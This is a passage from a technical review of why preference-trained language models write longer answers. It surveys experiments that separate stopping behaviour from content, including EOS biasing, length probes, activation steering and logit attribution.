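Dividing by $1-h_B(x)$ renormalises B's probabilities for the tokens that continue the text, so that in the hybrid they add up to A's probability of continuing. Suppose that after some sentence the reference model stops with probability 0.2 and writes "However" with probability 0.12, while the tuned model's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.27. A hybrid with the tuned model's stopping and the reference model's content stops with probability 0.1 and writes "However" with probability 0.9 × 0.12/0.8, or 0.135. With the roles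 reversed, the hybrid stops with probability 0.2 and writes "However" with probability 0.24.

The two original models and the two hybrids make four combinations. The lengths here are invented.

| Stop probability from | Other tokens from | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Reference model | 200 |
| Tuned model | Reference model | 290 |
| Reference model | Tuned model | 260 |
| Tuned model | Tuned model | 360 |

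Preference training added 160 tokens in this example. Switching to the tuned model's stopping behavior adds 90 tokens to the reference model's content and 100 to the tuned model's, so stopping accounts for 90 to 100 of the 160 tokens and content for the other 60 to 70. The estimates differ because the effect of stopping later can depend on the content, since a later stop adds more tokens if the text has longer paragraphs between its natural endings.

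A gap of 10 tokens between two estimates is hard to measure. If lengths have a standard deviation of 120 tokens and the researcher draws 1,000 independent responses from each combination, each average has a standard error of about 4 tokens, and the gap has a standard error of about 8 because it depends on all four averages. The main effects would be clear, but the researcher could not tell whether they interact.

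The comparison works best with sampling. Under greedy decoding, a response can run longer because the most likely next word has become more probable, even if the stop probability is unchanged. Suppose the only stop token has probability 0.3 and the most likely next word has 30 percent of the remaining probability, or 0.21. The response ends because the stop token is the most likely token. If training raises that word's share to 60 percent, its probability becomes 0.42 and the response continues. Under the swap, this would count as an effect of content, which is formally right but not what most people mean by a model planning to write more.

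Like measurements on fixed text, the swap can't distinguish general EOS suppression from a larger plan that lowers the stop probability. A fifth run could help. It would keep the reference model's content and shift its log-odds of stopping by whatever constant gives the same average of 290 tokens. The two sets of responses could then be compared prompt by prompt. If the tuned model's stopping lengthens lists much more than one-line answers and the constant shift does not, general EOS suppression is a poor description of what training did.

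Each hybrid also applies one model's stopping decisions to text that model would not have written. Suppose the tuned model stops only after offering further help, and the reference model never makes that offer. A hybrid that combines the reference model's content with the tuned model's stopping may then run far past a finished answer. Text of this kind tends to be poor. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) reports that older dialogue models, when forced past the natural end of a sentence, produced strings of punctuation, repeated clauses, or afterthoughts that contradicted the previous sentence. A few such responses could inflate the 290, so the researcher should check medians and repetition as well as averages.

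A search found no published studies that make this swap in text. The closest experiment on text switches whole models partway through a response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had a DPO-trained Llama 3 model write the first $t$ tokens and its supervised fine-tuned reference model write the rest. For a given amount of drift from the reference model, these responses scored higher on a reward model than responses from a baseline that blended the two models' probabilities at every token. They did not report response length. If responses stayed long when the reference model took over after 50 tokens, the tuned model's opening must have set up much of the extra length. If they shrank to the reference model's usual length, the cause would be what the tuned model does later, including whether it stops.

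### Stopping earlier in image captions

The closest test for separating the effect of when a model stops from the effect of what it says comes from image captioning. Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that describes images, with four versions that other groups had preference-tuned to mention fewer objects that aren't in the picture. All four hallucinated less, but they also had lower recall, meaning they named a smaller share of the objects that are in the picture. Lee asked how much of the fall in hallucination the base model could reproduce just by stopping earlier.

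To find out, Lee added a positive EOS bias to the base model and plotted its hallucination rate against its recall as the bias grew. Under greedy decoding, a positive bias can only cut the unbiased caption short, at the first step where it lifts EOS above every other token. Recording the EOS margin (the EOS logit minus the highest other logit) at each step of a single pass therefore gives the whole curve. If the margin is −4, −2.5 and +1 at the ends of a caption's three sentences, and lower everywhere else, the unbiased caption has all three sentences. A bias between 2.5 and 4 cuts it to two, and a larger bias cuts it to one. In a check on 16 images at five biases, the cut captions matched direct generation every time. With sampling, each bias needs its own run.

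The next table gives the results for 500 images. The hallucination rate is the share of object mentions that refer to something not in the image. The last two columns show how much of the fall in that rate the base model reproduced when the bias was set to match the tuned model's recall or word count.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Recall | Words | Reproduced at equal recall | Reproduced at equal length |
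|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 61% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 77% | 14% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 86% | 22% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | too uncertain | 24% |

Early stopping can reproduce most of the change that preference training made to these models' hallucination rates. On a second set of 500 images, at equal recall, it reproduced 58 percent of the change for RLAIF-V, 61 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 74 percent for CSR.

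The tuned models do not necessarily stop early. To match RLAIF-V's recall, the base model had to stop after about 52 words, while RLAIF-V wrote 93. RLAIF-V names as few real objects as a base-model caption little more than half as long, so its content must have changed. Lee makes no causal claim about training, but the table is a warning for studies of text because an EOS bias that reproduces one effect of preference training may be unrelated to how training produced that effect.

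RLAIF-V also complicates the use of fixed text to measure suppression. When Lee ran it over the base model's captions, its log-probability of EOS at sentence ends averaged 9.5 lower than the base model's, which makes EOS about 13,000 times less likely. The average may exaggerate the typical change, but a drop anywhere near that size should produce extremely long captions if it applied everywhere. RLAIF-V's own captions were only about four words longer than the base model's, and an EOS bias of −10 lengthened them only from 93 words to 98. The model evidently gives EOS a very low probability in text it would not have written but a high probability at the end of its own captions, and a constant shift in the EOS logit cannot produce both results.

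On the same fixed captions, RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of hallucinated objects by 6.9 and of real ones by 2.7. Most of this gap disappeared when Lee substituted a different image, so it depended largely on what the image showed. The other three models had much smaller gaps that did not depend on having the right image.

Lengthening captions with a negative EOS bias restored only 2 to 9 percent of the recall that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR had lost, because the added text mostly repeated objects already named. One CHAIR-DPO caption grew from 82 words to 132 without naming a new kind of object. Some repeats may refer to a second chair or another person, which the measure doesn't count. On a second benchmark, recovery was 8 to 24 percent. HA-DPO had lost little recall and regained over half of what it lost, but at the bias needed to match the base model, about 61 percent of its captions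 ran into the 512-token limit.

The base model's ordinary caption of the same image named 47 or 48 percent of the real object categories that the three tuned models missed, while the tuned models' own lengthened captions named 2 to 13 percent. The tuned models had described the image differently, and lengthening their captions recovered few of the objects they had left out.

Asking for a shorter caption also has a different effect from cutting one short. When Lee asked the base model to describe an image briefly, its captions averaged 74 words and 11.5 percent of their object mentions were hallucinated. When the ordinary captions were cut to the same recall, the rate was 13.2 percent. The difference could be due to chance on these images, but it was clearer on the second benchmark.

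These results are strong evidence that preference training can change content in ways that stopping later doesn't undo. They are weak evidence about why answers grow, because three of the four tuned models wrote shorter captions than the base model and the fourth wrote captions that were barely longer. A model that keeps writing can also add new content more easily when answering an open question than when describing a picture.

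### Training against EOS alone

Making EOS less probable can also change the content of a response. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) trained three captioning models only to make EOS less probable. The models had previously learned to write captions of about 10 words. Each model wrote a caption, and training then lowered the log-probability of the EOS token that had ended it. The training used no human preferences, reward model or example captions to guide what the models added. It continued until captions reached 60 tokens.

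In the published examples, the models rewrote their captions from the beginning. If they had only learned to stop later, they would have kept their old captions and added to the end. One model first described a dining table and chairs in the middle of a room. During training, it began to call the room a living room and place the table in a corner near the kitchen. It added sentences about a tablecloth and an open doorway only later. Another model added a house with lights to its caption of two children by a Christmas tree, but the caption remained a single sentence.

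For comparison, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva blocked EOS during decoding in the original models, without further training. The next table gives average caption length and a coherence score from 1 to 5, assigned by GPT-4o, on a set of images with detailed human descriptions.

| Model | Original | EOS blocked in decoding | Trained against EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 12 words, 3.10 | 42 words, 2.14 | 34 words, 2.41 |
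| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 10 words, 3.03 | 31 words, 2.17 | 39 words, 3.51 |
| PaliGemma | 10 words, 3.42 | 34 words, 2.02 | 23 words, 3.41 |

With EOS blocked, the models tended to string several short captions together. When trained against EOS, two of the three models stayed about as coherent as before or became more coherent. The exception, BLIP-2 with OPT, used the newline token as EOS, while its underlying language model had learned a different EOS token. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva suspect that this mismatch hurt its longer captions.

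Much of the added text was informative. BLIP-2 with FlanT5 named 61 percent of the reference objects in its captions, up from 44 percent, although hallucinated objects also rose from 2.4 to 7.3 percent. With PaliGemma's longer captions, a separate retrieval model picked the right image out of 1,000 city scenes 59 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. Lee's lengthened captions added almost no information by comparison. One likely reason is that a 10-word caption leaves most of a picture undescribed, while Lee's models had already written 75 words or more. Lee also changed EOS only during decoding, so the models had no chance to reorganise the text before it.

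In BLIP-2 with FlanT5, the EOS probability dropped, rose substantially, and then dropped again as captions began to lengthen quickly. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva have no simple explanation for this pattern. They argue that the penalty makes whole families of captions that lead to an early end less likely, and that the model moves toward captions with a different structure instead of postponing EOS. They did not test this mechanism, and they gave examples of where the new detail appears but did not measure it.

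A more specific explanation is that they updated only the parts that pass information from the image to the language model and froze everything else. The EOS probability could therefore fall only if the language model received different information about the image, which influences every word of the caption. DPO and RLHF usually update the language model's weights, which may let them change the EOS probability more directly. The decoding method may have contributed too. Beam search compares whole candidate captions, so making one ending less probable can lead it to choose a caption with a different opening. Blocking EOS completely is also an extreme method to compare against, and a moderate bias against EOS might have done better.

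Even so, the experiment establishes that pressure on EOS during training can change content throughout a response, which limits what the four-way comparison can show. If DPO lowered the EOS logit and the model responded by writing more detailed openings, the swap would show the extra length as an effect of content. That result would be correct for the finished models but wouldn't identify which part of the training signal caused the change.

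### Changes at the start of a response

A preference-tuned model's next-token probabilities differ most from the reference model's near the beginning of a response. If training only postponed the stop, the two models would write much the same text until the reference model finished. Qi and colleagues had their DPO model respond to 1,000 instructions and used KL divergence to measure how far its next-token probabilities were from the reference model's at every position. The divergence was highest over the first tokens and fell as the response went on. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* reports the same pattern for DPO versions of three instruction-tuned models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families.

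The pattern is good evidence that DPO changes content early, but it cannot rule out EOS suppression later, because EOS suppression would barely show in these curves. In the invented model with 20-token sentences, halving the odds of stopping makes the average response 80 percent longer, but the KL divergence is only about 0.028 at each sentence end and 0.0014 when averaged over all 20 tokens. The scale of Qi and colleagues' curve reaches 0.35, so a change in stopping large enough to explain most of the growth in length could be invisible on it.

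Some of the decline after the opening would also occur without preference training, because both models usually have fewer likely next tokens to choose among later in a response, which leaves them less room to differ. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next tokens available to a model and found that it usually falls over the course of a response in both base and chat models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the number jumped and then fell again.

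Yang and colleagues found that chat models had as few as 1.2 effective choices at the start of a response, compared with 12 in the corresponding base models. Supervised fine-tuning caused much of this narrowing. In one set of models tested on story writing, it cut the average number of choices from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it only to 2.17. In another family, DPO narrowed the choices less than supervised fine-tuning did in a 7-billion-parameter model, but more in a 13-billion-parameter one.

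Yang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter base model write most of each response, with a much smaller chat model supplying a single word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's later choices then became much more predictable. If an opening such as a promise of several tips leads a model to write a long answer, preference training could lengthen responses by changing a handful of early tokens. Neither this experiment nor the KL curves shows that this happens, since a different opening can change tone or politeness without adding length.

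Qi and colleagues provide another kind of evidence that early text is important. They trained on only the initial portion of both responses in every preference pair. The next table gives the length-corrected win rates of a Llama 3.1 8B model after DPO.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.5% |
| Full responses | 24.9% |
| First 50% of each response | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 24.9% |
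| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |

Cutting a response in half removes its real ending, so the benefit of DPO on this benchmark did not depend on the model seeing where good answers stop. The comparison covers only win rates, so it does not show whether the answers still grew. Half of a long response is also still longer than half of a short one, so a model could have learned from the shortened pairs that longer is better.

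*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* goes further by multiplying each token's contribution to the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks over the response. At the recommended setting, each token has 2 percent less weight than the one before it, so the EOS token of a 300-token response has about 0.2 percent of the first token's weight. For Gemma 2 9B, trained on its own responses, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0 to 57.2 percent. The paper also reports significantly shorter answers. Giving later tokens more weight produced worse results than plain DPO.

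The shorter answers have more than one explanation. The shrinking weights remove most of the direct pressure on EOS late in a response, but they also remove most of the reward for the extra material in a long chosen response and reduce the differences in weight between pairs. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn most of what annotators prefer about the beginning of a response without also learning to write long answers.

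### Shared outlines

Comparing many answers to the same prompt provides evidence that tuned models follow a plan over the whole length of a response. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) drew 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts from chat models trained with RLHF and from their base models. They aligned the responses with software that biologists use for genetic sequences, then looked for text that recurred in the same place.

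On average, 60 percent of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt contained the same 10-word or 10-token sequence, almost twice the share for the base models. About a quarter shared a sequence of 25 words or tokens. When Llama 2 70B Chat was asked how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly every answer used the same phrases in the same order, with varying text between them. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and liken them to a bullet-point outline. They found no such structure in the base model's responses, even after adjusting the sampling to make both models' outputs about equally varied overall.

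An outline of this kind would largely determine a response's length. If nearly every answer covers the same six points, the model stops after the sixth, and a longer outline produces a longer answer even without a general tendency to stop later. Li and colleagues also found that responses overlapped most near the beginning and again near the end, so the models tended to close with similar text. That fits the narrow spread of lengths that Shi and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B.

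But shared wording does not prove that the model represents the whole outline when it starts, because each anchor phrase may simply make the next one likely. Li and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict the next few tokens more accurately from the RLHF model's activations than from the base model's, but they tested only up to three tokens beyond the one the model was about to write. A sentence can be predictable that far ahead even if the model has no plan for the rest of the answer. Whether it has such a plan is a question for length probes.

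The larger problem with the evidence is the baseline. Li and colleagues compared RLHF models with pretrained base models, so their results combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Supervised fine-tuning alone may teach a model to answer in a standard format with an introduction, a list and a conclusion. To attribute longer outlines to preference training, a researcher would have to align responses from the supervised reference model and the preference-tuned model, then count the anchor spans in each. More spans in the tuned model's responses would suggest that it adds content, while the same spans followed by loosely connected text would suggest that it stops later.

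## Testing whether the length is planned before writing starts

If preference training leads a model to plan longer answers, the extra length may be predictable from its activations after it has processed the prompt and before it starts writing. Length probes test for this. They can partly predict answer length in many models, but no published study appears to have used one to compare a reference model with its preference-tuned version.

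### Training a length probe

The researcher lets the model answer a few thousand prompts and records the length $T$ of each answer. A second pass through the network, with its weights frozen, collects the activations $a$ at the last token of each prompt. The probe is a linear formula,

$$\hat{T} = w \cdot a + c$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ that minimise the squared error of the predicted lengths. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts. A probe for use during generation has the same form, but it reads the activations after every token and predicts how many tokens remain, $r_t = T - t$.

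A more powerful probe might compute the length from task information in the activations, while a linear probe can only add up quantities already there.

A low error means little without baselines. If most answers in a dataset have similar lengths, always guessing the median will do well. A predictor given only the prompt's length and vocabulary may also do well, because some kinds of question get longer answers. During generation, the probe should also beat a countdown that takes the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracts one for every token written. If it can't, the later activations add no information about length that a linear probe can read.

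### Predicted lengths in three chat models

Merzouk and colleagues trained probes on chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B to predict response length. Two of their seven datasets asked the model to count up or down to a given number, so the prompt fixed the length. The other five contained ordinary questions, mostly on mathematics, science and general knowledge. For these five, the probe's error at the end of the prompt was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from guessing the median length.

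The next table gives the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns of numbers show the error in predicting total length at the end of the prompt. The other three show the error in predicting remaining length, averaged over every position in the answer.

| Dataset | Total: median | Total: probe | Remaining: median | Remaining: countdown | Remaining: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
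| GSM8K, school mathematics | 59 | 42 | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 166 | 115 | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 204 | 117 | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| OpenThoughts, long reasoning | 212 | 142 | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 58 | 44 | 61 | 61 | 50 |

Surface features of the prompt explain a good part of the probe's result. On GSM8K, a regression that used only the prompt's length and words cut the error from 58.7 tokens to 50.5, half the improvement that the probe achieved. Sampled answers to the same problem have a spread of 35 tokens, which limits how far the error can fall. Of the possible improvement, the probe achieved 69 percent and the regression 34 percent.

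The estimate also changes as the model writes. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe that read every token beat the median. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, tied in two and did worse in five. On TriviaQA, Llama's countdown was no better than the median, so the estimate at the end of the prompt was of little use once the model began writing.

Companies that run language models can schedule work better if they can estimate which answers will be long. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, predicted length from the model's activations with 29 percent less error than the best earlier method. They also updated the estimate at every step, because sampling can produce answers of very different lengths from the same prompt.

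Merzouk and colleagues found that the predicted remaining length jumped when a model began to correct itself. Qwen3-4B wrote the token "Wait" 55 times in its answers to the GSM8K test problems. The prediction rose by an average of 73 tokens at that word, compared with a fall of 0.7 at other tokens from similar positions in similarly hard-to-predict answers. In one example, it jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. Such a rise would be expected if the model had just detected that it had more work to do. But the probe may only have learned that a lot of text usually follows "Wait", and the test did not separate the two explanations.

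### What a readable length shows

A probe may be able to read a response's length from the model's activations even if the model does not use that information. If a prompt asks for the planets of the solar system, the activations of a model that can answer it will reflect the topic and the request for a list, and a probe can learn that such lists are short. A probe can also predict length from difficulty. A problem that takes six steps gets a longer answer than one that takes two, and a model has to represent the problem to solve it. A probe that predicts length better than the prompt's surface features do may still be relying on difficulty, since the wording of a problem is a poor guide to how many steps it takes.

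Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, point to earlier evidence that probes can detect features a model does not use for its task. They measured planning without a probe, by compressing activations into a small set of codes and calculating how much the codes from before and after a given point have in common. The activations held information about distant tokens when a task required a long horizon, but mostly about the next few tokens when local syntax was enough. Results on mathematics problems may therefore not carry over to open-ended chat.

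*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* provides some direct evidence for chat. It trained small nonlinear probes on general chat prompts and found that predicted and actual lengths correlated strongly in four chat models. The models did far worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their own answers. They evidently could not report much of the length information that the probes found, but it might still have influenced when their answers ended.

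Comparing several answers to the same prompt would remove the effect of difficulty. If a probe could predict after the first sentence which of ten answers would be longest, its prediction would depend on information specific to that answer. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem but used them only to measure the spread in length.

### Steering the predicted length

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. In Llama-3.1-8B, Merzouk and colleagues steered the length of answers by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations at one layer, at every position of the answer. At layer 24, the strongest steering in their chosen range lengthened GSM8K answers from an average of 227 tokens to 283, and steering in the opposite direction shortened them to 155. The unsteered model gave the steered text a somewhat lower probability, so the text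 had changed, but not drastically.

The effect was less consistent at other layers. At layer 16, a push half as strong sent 67 percent of answers to the length cap. At layer 8, the same push made answers shorter instead of longer. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 after seeing these results. They did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct, or test whether random directions of the same size also changed length.

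Steering at every position gives little evidence about whether the model plans length before writing. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama's 32 layers, so a constant shift there may lower the EOS logit much as an EOS bias does. A better test would change the activations only at the end of the prompt. If the answer were still longer, the estimate formed before writing would have affected its length. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because their results do not show that the model uses the estimate without steering.

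### Reasoning models and the end-of-thinking token

A reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer, and a special end-of-thinking token separates the two. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activations at the token that opens the reasoning. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was above 0.8.

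That figure is hard to interpret by itself. The problems came from MATH, which rates their difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and harder problems get longer reasoning. Sheng and colleagues do not report how well the level alone would have predicted length, so part of the correlation may only show that the activations differ between hard and easy problems.

Their next step used the levels directly. They averaged the activations for each level and subtracted the level 1 average from each of the other four:

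$$d_i = m_i - m_1$$

The four difference vectors had cosine similarities around 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the same $m_1$ from each average would alone produce similarities of only about 0.5 if the averages were otherwise independent and equally variable. The vectors also grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens. This is good evidence that a single direction tracks difficulty. It doesn't show whether the models use that direction to set length, because the vectors were computed from difficulty levels without using lengths.

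Sheng and colleagues tested this by adding multiples of the average vector at every layer and position. Shifting the activations toward easier problems shortened the reasoning, and shifting them toward harder ones usually lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The results for two of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were as follows.

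| Model | Strongest push toward shorter reasoning | No push | Strongest push toward longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 tokens, 6% correct | 6,998 tokens, 34% correct | 8,380 tokens, 40% correct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 tokens, 15% correct | 6,366 tokens, 51% correct | 5,137 tokens, 50% correct |

Pushing the 14-billion-parameter model toward longer reasoning made its reasoning shorter. Pushing either model toward shorter reasoning severely reduced its accuracy. The models may have needed the lost reasoning, or the push may have damaged something else.

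Steering toward longer reasoning also lowered the logit of the end-of-thinking token, and steering toward shorter reasoning raised it. This logit changed much more than the logits of EOS or randomly chosen tokens. The result links length planning to stopping, because a direction present before the first reasoning token affects the token that ends the reasoning.

If chat models use EOS in a similar way, a plan for a longer response could by itself cause the fall in EOS probability seen after DPO. This is an analogy, since Sheng and colleagues studied the length of reasoning and found that EOS itself changed much less.

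They argue that the change in the logit is a result of planning and not its cause, because multiplying the end-of-thinking logit by a constant did not reproduce the effect of steering. With a factor of 0.8, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reasoned for 16,159 tokens on average, close to the cap of 16,384, and got almost nothing right. With a factor of 2, reasoning length changed little in four of the five models. In the fifth, the reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and accuracy dropped from 92 to 56 percent.

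However, multiplying a logit is a poor substitute for shifting it. Suppose the end-of-thinking logit is −5 in the middle of the reasoning and 30 at its natural end. Doubling gives −10 and 60, so the model stops where it would have stopped anyway. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers the second value to 24, so the reasoning continues if any other token has a logit of 25. Adding a constant bias equal to the average shift that steering produced would have been a fairer comparison.

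Sheng and colleagues also infer that the control is "not superficial" because steering raised the logits of words such as "Hmm" and "Wait". But the increases were tiny, with the logit of "Wait" rising by less than one ten-millionth at the strongest setting. A sample answer is more persuasive. Asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the unsteered model tried several methods over 2,253 tokens. When steered toward shorter reasoning, it opened differently, paired the terms and finished within a few sentences. Truncating the original reasoning could not have produced that text, although sampling could explain a single example.

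### Counting words and following length instructions

A model with a target length would also need to track how much it has written. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network to predict the number of tokens generated so far while models shortened sentences. The network often explained more than 95 percent of the variance in that number using the output of the second attention layer. This does not show that the models planned their length, because the count covers only what has already been written, and older recurrent networks kept track of length too.

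Moon and colleagues then scaled the individual activations most closely related to the count. In one example from Llama-2-13B-Chat, multiplying ten of them by −10 turned a seven-word summary into a 19-word one, and multiplying them by 10 cut it to six words. Scaling the ten least related activations changed nothing, which makes the effect look more specific than that of Merzouk and colleagues' steering. However, in models with grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, the scaling did not control length effectively until the models were fine-tuned on the task.

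Training can also change how well a probe predicts the final length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a requested number of words. Their method, also called LARFT, combines a reward for hitting the target with practice at counting the words in the model's own answers. They ran the same kind of linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, after training with the length reward alone, and after LARFT. The probe's predictions at the first generated token correlated most strongly with final length after LARFT.

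This is close to the comparison needed for preference training, but all 100 prompts in the test stated a target length, so the higher correlation need not reflect a better internal plan. A probe that picks up only the requested length will predict response length better if the model follows the request more closely. The model did follow requests more closely on a larger benchmark, where the average deviation from the target fell from 31 percent to 17 percent with the reward alone and to 11 percent with LARFT.

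Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that counting words and writing to a requested length are separate skills. Training models only to count words hardly changed their ability to write to a requested length. But models that practised counting before training with the length reward gained about four points more from it, on average, than models that did not.

### The missing comparison

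*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* found stronger correlations between predicted and actual length in chat models than in their base versions. This comparison cannot establish how preference training lengthens answers, because the base models needed worked examples in the prompt and the chat models had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as any preference training. The average predicted length is also a more relevant measure than correlation, which would stay the same if preference training doubled every planned length and every answer.

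A suitable pair of models is easy to make. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) reports that DPO roughly doubled the length of a supervised Llama-3.1-8B's answers. A researcher could train a length probe on the supervised model, then apply it unchanged to both models' activations at the end of the same prompts. Because the prompts are the same, their wording and difficulty can't explain a higher prediction for the tuned model. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on scheduling, notes that the activations at the end of a prompt reflect the model that will answer as well as the text.

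The probe trained on the original model has to be applied to the tuned model unchanged. A least-squares probe's average prediction matches the average length of its training answers, so a new probe trained on the tuned model would predict longer answers whatever caused the growth. The figures below are invented and assume that the average answer grew from 200 tokens to 360.

| What preference training changed | Old probe, reference model | Old probe, tuned model | New probe, tuned model |
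|---|---|---|---|
| Only the EOS logit | 200 | 200 | 360 |
| The planned length | 200 | 360 | 360 |

If the old probe predicts a longer answer, that would be evidence that the model plans the extra length before writing. If the prediction is unchanged and the stop probability is lower at the ends of the reference model's answers, that would be evidence for later stopping. A prediction of 260 would suggest that both contributed.

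Even if single predictions are off by 40 or 50 tokens, random errors shift an average over 1,000 prompts by only a token or two. Systematic errors are more serious, because preference training changes activations for many reasons and the old probe may be inaccurate on the new ones. Probes can fail even within one model. When Merzouk and colleagues moved probes between datasets, those trained on ordinary questions beat the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases, and those trained on counting tasks did so in 2 of 28.

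The old probe should also be applied to a third model, trained on the same preference pairs with a method that keeps answers short, such as LD-DPO. If this model's predicted length rises as much as the DPO model's, the probe is picking up general drift. The length cap also needs to be high. Merzouk and colleagues excluded answers that reached their cap of 1,024 tokens, which removed about a third of Llama's answers on OpenThoughts. Applying the same rule to a tuned model would discard many of the long answers the comparison is meant to explain.

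Even if the predicted length at the end of the prompt is the same for both models, the tuned model might still plan a longer answer after its first few words. To check, the researcher could run both models over the same fixed answers and record the predicted remaining length and the stop probability at the end of each sentence. If the predicted remaining length is already 100 tokens higher for the tuned model after the first sentence, that model is probably planning a longer answer. If the predictions agree until the last sentence and only the stop probability differs there, later stopping is the better explanation.

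A higher prediction from the probe would still be only correlational evidence. To test whether the planned length causes the extra length, the researcher could reset the tuned model's activations along the probe's direction to the reference model's value, only at the end of the prompt, and then let the tuned model write its answer. As a control, the researcher could change the activations by the same amount along random directions. If only the reset along the probe's direction shortened the answers, that would suggest the planned length contributes to the extra length. The researcher could then use the four-way swap of stopping and content to measure how much of this effect passes through the stop token.

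## Finding where in the network the stopping decision is made

Stop probabilities and length probes can show that a tuned model's behaviour or activations have changed, but not which part of the network is responsible. The EOS margin is a sum of contributions from individual components, so researchers can measure how much each one contributes. Nobody appears to have published this breakdown for a model before and after preference training, but the methods are well established, and smaller networks give some idea of what a stopping mechanism can look like.

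### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of the text. In the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds to it twice. First, a set of attention heads adds information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network, made of thousands of units called neurons, processes each token's vector separately and adds its output.

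After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final token and takes its dot product with a stored output vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits. Information about the earlier text can reach the final token only through attention, so a feed-forward layer at that position can help detect that an answer is complete only by using information that attention heads have already moved there.

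### Attributing the EOS margin

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the amounts that each component adds. Write $c_i$ for the output of component $i$ at the final token, counting the token's own embedding as a component. Many current models rescale the sum of these outputs by dividing it by its root-mean-square size $s$ and multiplying each entry by a learned gain $g$. With $w_{\mathrm{EOS}}$ and $w_r$ for the output vectors of EOS and its strongest rival, the EOS margin is

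$$m = \sum_i \frac{(w_{\mathrm{EOS}} - w_r)\cdot(g \odot c_i)}{s}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The rival's vector has to be subtracted because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. A component that raises EOS by 3 and "However" by 4 makes stopping less likely relative to "However".

Here are invented contributions at the end of an answer that the reference model finished, with "However" as the rival in both models.

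| Component | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and early layers | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Middle layers | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| One late attention head | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| EOS margin | +1.3 | −0.2 |

Under greedy decoding, the reference model stops here and the tuned model continues. The late head accounts for 1.4 of the 1.5 drop, but it may only be passing on a signal that training changed elsewhere.

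Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, used direct logit attribution on a decision that resembles stopping. They trained one-layer transformers to write paths through a fixed graph, and to write an abort token if the last step did not follow an edge of the graph. After an invalid step, the feed-forward layer contributed +22.4 to the margin of the abort token over the best next node, while everything before that layer contributed −1.0. When the researchers replaced the previous node with one that made the last step valid, the feed-forward contribution fell to −10.2, while the contribution from everything before it changed only slightly, to −1.7.

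Attention contributes to the decision, though its role isn't visible in these numbers. Stopping both heads from reading the previous node lowered the probability of aborting from 0.99 to 0.008. The heads fetch the previous node, and the feed-forward layer checks it against the current one. Feng and colleagues prove that adding separate scores for the two nodes cannot perform this check in general, because validity depends on the pair.

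Whether an answer is complete also depends on how the text so far relates to the question, so chat models may divide the computation in a similar way. This is only an analogy, because the abort token marks a mistake rather than a finished answer, and the models learned it from purpose-built examples.

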